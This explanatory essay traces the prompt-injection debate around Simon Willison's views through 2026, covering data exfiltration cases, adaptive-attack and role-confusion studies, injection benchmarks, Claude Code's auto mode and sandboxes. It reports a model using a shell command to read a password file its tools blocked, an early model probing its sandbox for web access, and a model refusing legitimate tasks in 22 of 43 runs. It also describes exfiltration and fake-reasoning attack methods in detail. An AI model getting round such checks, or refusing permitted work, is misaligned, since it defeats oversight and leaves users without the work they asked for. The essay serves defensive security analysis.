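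Willison (2026) wrote on 5 June that the mode "looks really good to me". He approved of it because it cuts off external communication with deterministic controls and doesn't let an AI system that an attacker might subvert decide when they apply. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined attempt to steal their data.

OpenAI's own statements largely support him. In February, it wrote that it had disabled some features entirely in Lockdown Mode because it could not give strong deterministic guarantees for them, and that the industry had not fully addressed the risks of some network features. Those features are available in ordinary use. This suggests that the default settings lack such guarantees, but it does not show how often an attack on them would succeed. OpenAI maintained that most users do not need Lockdown Mode. In June, The Decoder's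 *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* quoted the company's view that prompt injection was "not currently a major risk", though its effects could grow.

The Decoder called the mode a band-aid because malicious text in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer, but Willison had praised it only as a barrier to data theft. The mode's exceptions matter more than that criticism. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, says it does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent, and that users can switch it off for a single chat. In workplaces, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to permit any action whose result an attacker might see, which would rule out a public pull request like the one in the GitHub case. The company does not guarantee that the mode prevents exfiltration.

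### Holes in the rules

After EchoLeak, allow-lists let data through in other products too. In September 2025, researchers found that Salesforce's agent could load images from a domain whose registration had expired, so they registered it and received customer data. Two months later, the security company PromptArmor found that the default allow-list for Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests. Antigravity also blocked its file-reading tools from opening a file of passwords, but the model used a shell command to read it instead.

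Anthropic made a subtler mistake. Its general-purpose agent Claude Cowork, released in January 2026, ran in an environment that could contact only listed domains, but one of these was Anthropic's own API. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a malicious document could make the agent upload the user's files through that API to the attacker's account, where the attacker could download them. PromptArmor wrote that the flaw was known but unresolved before the launch. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine. In March, Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* described an attack on ordinary Claude chats that stole data through the same file service.

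In May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork leaked files through messages to the user's own inbox. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how the agent could send email and Teams messages without approval. A message could contain an external image, and opening the message sent the data out.

The rule on Claude's web fetching failed in July. Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found a way to steal data without making Claude compose an address. Claude could follow links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site whose pages offered many links and persuaded Claude to spell out an answer by choosing among them. With 26 links, one per letter, each request revealed one letter, so a ten-letter name would take ten requests. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped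 the tool from following links in fetched pages.

The software worked as documented. Since September 2025, Anthropic's documentation had listed addresses from earlier fetches as permitted, and Willison's comments at the time focused on other weaknesses. The rule blocked addresses the model composed itself, as its designers intended, but they had not accounted for the information the model could leak by choosing which existing address to fetch.

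In each of these cases the agent could still communicate externally, so none of them refutes the principle that an agent without that ability cannot leak data. They are evidence, though, that the ability is hard to remove. Willison's own post called the ways to send data out "almost limitless", and Microsoft, Salesforce, Google and Anthropic each overlooked one. Several of the mistakes also reflect a basic weakness in approving destinations by domain name. A domain name identifies who runs a server, but the safety of a transfer depends on who can read the data once it arrives. Anthropic runs its own API, for example, but attackers can have accounts there too. A rule for Cowork that also checked whose account would receive the upload would have stopped PromptArmor's attack. Lockdown Mode avoids much of this difficulty by removing features outright, but this makes the product less useful, and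 OpenAI does not recommend the mode to most people.

Developers who rely on allow-lists have to foresee dangerous routes, much as those who rely on filters have to foresee dangerous phrasings. Allow-lists are still easier to examine, because they permit a limited number of destinations and an engineer can check whether an attacker could read the data sent to each one.

Repairing a rule also achieves more than retraining a filter, which only lowers the success rate. Before Anthropic's repair, Claude's tool let through every request to open a link from a fetched page, and only the model's judgement protected the user's data from Paul's page. The tool now blocks those links, so Paul's route fails every time. The repair closes only that route, though, and doesn't show how many others remain.

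## What better-trained models and AI monitors did to the argument (October 2025 to December 2026)

Willison's case against filters and training began with handmade examples on 2022 models. Much stronger evidence came in October 2025 with *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It argued that developers were testing their defenses badly, usually by replaying a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can study a defense and keep revising the malicious text until it gets through, which security researchers call an adaptive attack.

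### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

The team chose 12 published defenses, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. They included prompts that mark or repeat the trusted text, specially trained models, separate classifiers, and checks built around a secret the attacker does not know.

In the main automated attack on agents, a language model proposed several attack texts, software tried them on the defended agent, and a second model scored how close each came to working. The first model then revised the more promising ones, for up to 800 tries. The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

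Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original reports, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, stopped 98% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the search program succeeded against it in 96% of cases. Three of the four classifiers failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in each.

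These were the models and defenses of 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models a year later. GPT-5 Mini, with no added defense, resisted every fixed attack, but the search then beat it in 75% of scenarios. That result matters more for interpreting later tests, because it shows that a model can get a perfect score against attacks written for something else and still have a serious weakness.

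Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL or similar designs. Most of their attacks were bound to fail against agents that plan in advance.

### How models judge who is speaking

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) proposed a reason why training leaves gaps. Software tags each part of a model's input with its role, such as the user's message, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. A web page should carry less authority than the user. The researchers suspected that models judge a passage's role mostly by how it sounds.

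To test this, they wrote fake reasoning in the style of a model's private notes and put it in a user's message. The fake reasoning made models comply with harmful requests even when its argument was absurd, for example that a drug recipe was allowed because the user was wearing a green shirt. Having another model reword the notes to remove that style but keep the argument cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%.

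Adding fake reasoning to an injection also worked on agents. The researchers had agents summarize a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets. Ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. With fake reasoning added, they succeeded 56% to 70% of the time on every model.

They also trained a simple classifier to identify, from a model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a passage. In a conversation about gardening, the classifier still identified the model's reasoning as reasoning after the researchers had tagged it as the user's words. This suggests that models resist familiar attacks largely because they recognize them, and that they can't reliably tell where text came from. If so, training can make known attacks rarely succeed, but new ones could still work. The models tested date from 2025, so the study can't show how far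 later training has corrected this fault.

### Models that became much harder to fool

Evidence against Willison's argument grew quickly in 2026. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. Willison (2026) reported in June that about 6,000 attempts had failed. The assistant's prompt contained a short list of rules against revealing credentials or obeying commands in emails, the kind of defense Willison had called "prompt begging" three years earlier.

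But the challenge tested one assistant through one channel, and Opus 4.6 did far worse when it operated a computer through the screen. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's own tests of that setting, an attacker with 200 attempts got through 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts against the model failed.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July. The system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, gives results for 1,130 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, selected because they worked on several models. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against the previous Opus model and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with ten tries succeeded 33.6% of the time against Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections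 better than rivals*. The benchmarks differ, but that alone can't explain such a large improvement. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) still considered it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but wrote that developers were getting much better at blocking specific cases.

The system card also reports a harder test, in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It had practiced on these scenarios against earlier models. Against Opus 5, it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Probes, which scan incoming text for injected instructions, reduced its success to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios.

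The 99% argument assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. If every attempt had the same independent 0.56% chance of success, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 27 of the 40 scenarios. The successes were concentrated in 13, so the simple calculation overstates the danger to a typical target, although those 13 were still vulnerable. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practice on the exact target or try hundreds of times unnoticed. However, a failed attempt against an unmonitored coding agent may leave few traces.

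### A model that approves actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command that could do harm. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead. Probes first scan web pages, files and other tool results, and warn Claude about anything that looks like an injection. The classifier then blocks any action that looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked for. Claude can then look for a safer route or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers.

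Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported measurements of approval fatigue, which Willison had lacked in 2023. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. To test whether users were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

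The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than usual. Even so, the gap is very large. A tired user also adds little as a second check. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would steal data, commit fraud or do similar irreversible harm, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

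Auto mode probably contributed little to that zero. With auto mode and all permission checks off, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09%, or about 2 attempts in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720, so nearly all the protection came from the models' training. Auto mode made more difference in a browser test reported in the system card, for which professional testers had written attacks for 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 3.70% against Opus 5. With auto mode on, none succeeded against either model.

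### What zero successes show

Attacks that fail in every test may still have a success rate above zero. As in the 99% argument, if each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%, which is roughly 3 divided by *n*. For 720 attempts with no successes, the bound is about 0.42%.

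However, ten runs of the same attack on the same model are far from independent. The cautious approach is to count each scenario once. Zero failures then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 4.1% for the 72 scenarios and about 2.3% for the 129 browser scenarios.

These bounds are the highest rates that fit the results reasonably well, and the true rates may be far lower. They still matter for Willison's standard of proof because, at a rate of 0.42%, an attacker who could make 300 independent attempts would have about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. Even with the more favorable way of counting, the test can't rule out that the persistent attacker he has in mind would succeed.

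The two bounds also don't cover kinds of attack that nobody tried. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so they were a fair test of whether the newer models resist unfamiliar texts but a weak test of whether they resist an attacker who adapts to them. GPT-5 Mini's fall from a perfect score in 2025 shows how much such adaptation can matter. Carlini, who helped lead that study, also contributed to Anthropic's article, so the company knew of the problem.

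A separate exercise let attackers learn about the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had worked. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across that set and another that Anthropic had not seen. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The result does show that the same classifier can catch every attack in one set and miss some in another.

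### Willison's response

Willison's view of the models changed during 2026, but his advice changed very little. When auto mode appeared in March, he wrote that he trusted it far less than a robust sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. He remained unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they can give different answers to the same case. He also noticed that auto mode let Claude install the software packages a project already listed. This rule would not have stopped an attack discovered earlier that day, in which attackers had slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a popular package.

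In June, commenting on Irarrázaval's challenge, Willison granted that the laboratories' training appeared to be making injections much harder, which matched his own experience. He still advised against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, since 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. In 2022 he had objected that attackers would find the gap in a filter, but by 2026 he accepted that they might need skill and patience to do so, which excludes many ordinary attackers.

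An Anthropic employee joked in August that the company should have titled its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026) replied in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He fully accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but he doubted it could stop attacks that look like normal work. For example, a software package might come with instructions to run a helper program before its tests, and that program might steal every file it could reach. He did not see how any version of auto mode could catch this, because developers run such programs all the time.

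Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that these rates come from only five runs of each version. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with Rehberger that the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker is in a sandbox. Three days later he accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude ran hostile code without recognizing it and never followed an instruction from the attacker.

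The correction makes the result weaker evidence against Anthropic's claim about injection but stronger evidence for sandboxes. A model that could perfectly tell its user's instructions from everyone else's could still run a harmful program by mistake, and a sandbox would limit the damage whether the cause was an injection or a mistake.

*CARI* (2026) also found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex suppressed many overt attacks but remained vulnerable to ones resembling routine development work. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) simulated instructions that take effect later in a task and found newer models more robust, but unevenly.

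Stronger resistance can also stop a model from doing useful work. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) tested models on real hidden instructions found on GitHub. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of 43 runs, which blocked both the attack and the legitimate task. According to the study, small, fast models are the most exposed, because developers naturally choose them for agents that process every new bug report. Agents that run on these models don't benefit from the robustness of the best ones.

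### Sandboxes and layers

Willison prefers sandboxes because the operating system enforces their limits. In March he discussed an agent from the data company Snowflake that treated one command as safe to run without approval. An attacker hid a harmful command inside it. Willison concluded that developers should stop trying to judge commands by their wording and assume an agent could do anything its process is permitted to do. The operating system can then deny access to a password file however the request is phrased. He later explored what he calls an external sandbox, in which the agent stays outside and only the code it writes runs in isolation.

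A sandbox is only as secure as the limits it enforces. Coding agents usually need some network access to install packages and publish their work, so they face the same allow-list problems that left Claude Cowork exposed. Capable models also look for gaps in the sandbox. During internal use, Anthropic caught an early version of Opus 5 trying to reach the web from inside a sandbox with a technique similar to one an earlier model had exploited. The attempt failed because this sandbox did not have the flaw that the technique relied on. No attacker was involved, but an attacker who fooled the model could make use of the same skill.

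In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025), Google security engineers Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive had argued for combining the two kinds of defense. Their outer layer is ordinary software that checks each action against fixed rules, such as a block on any purchase above a set amount. Their inner layer consists of trained models and classifiers that judge what the rules can't anticipate. In their view, neither layer is enough alone, because fixed rules can't account for every context and a model's judgment offers no guarantee.

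The evidence from 2026 fits this position well. A well-trained model can often distinguish a helpful edit to a file from a harmful one when the agent has permission to make both, but fixed rules cannot. Rules are the better protection for whatever the owner could not bear to lose. Adding more AI layers is no substitute for them, since Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors did not stop their attacks. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

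### The predicted disaster

Willison had predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026. The phrase comes from sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, which described how organizations that break safety rules without consequence come to treat the violations as normal. In December 2025 Rehberger applied the idea to companies that trust the output of language models because nothing terrible has happened yet. Willison said this had worried him for some time.

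The nearest case he described involved Cline, a coding agent whose developers used Claude to sort incoming bug reports. The researcher Adnan Khan found that a report's title could make Claude run an attacker's code. Claude could not access the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared stored files with the process that could, and an attacker could tamper with those files to steal the credentials. Cline's developers did not act promptly on Khan's warning, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version. The alteration only installed OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Irarrázaval used in his challenge.

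The attacker could have delivered something far worse to Cline's users by the same route, but the harm was too small to fit the prediction. Willison wrote in May that the disaster had still not happened, and in August that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year. By early November, his collected posts on prompt injection recorded no attack on that scale.
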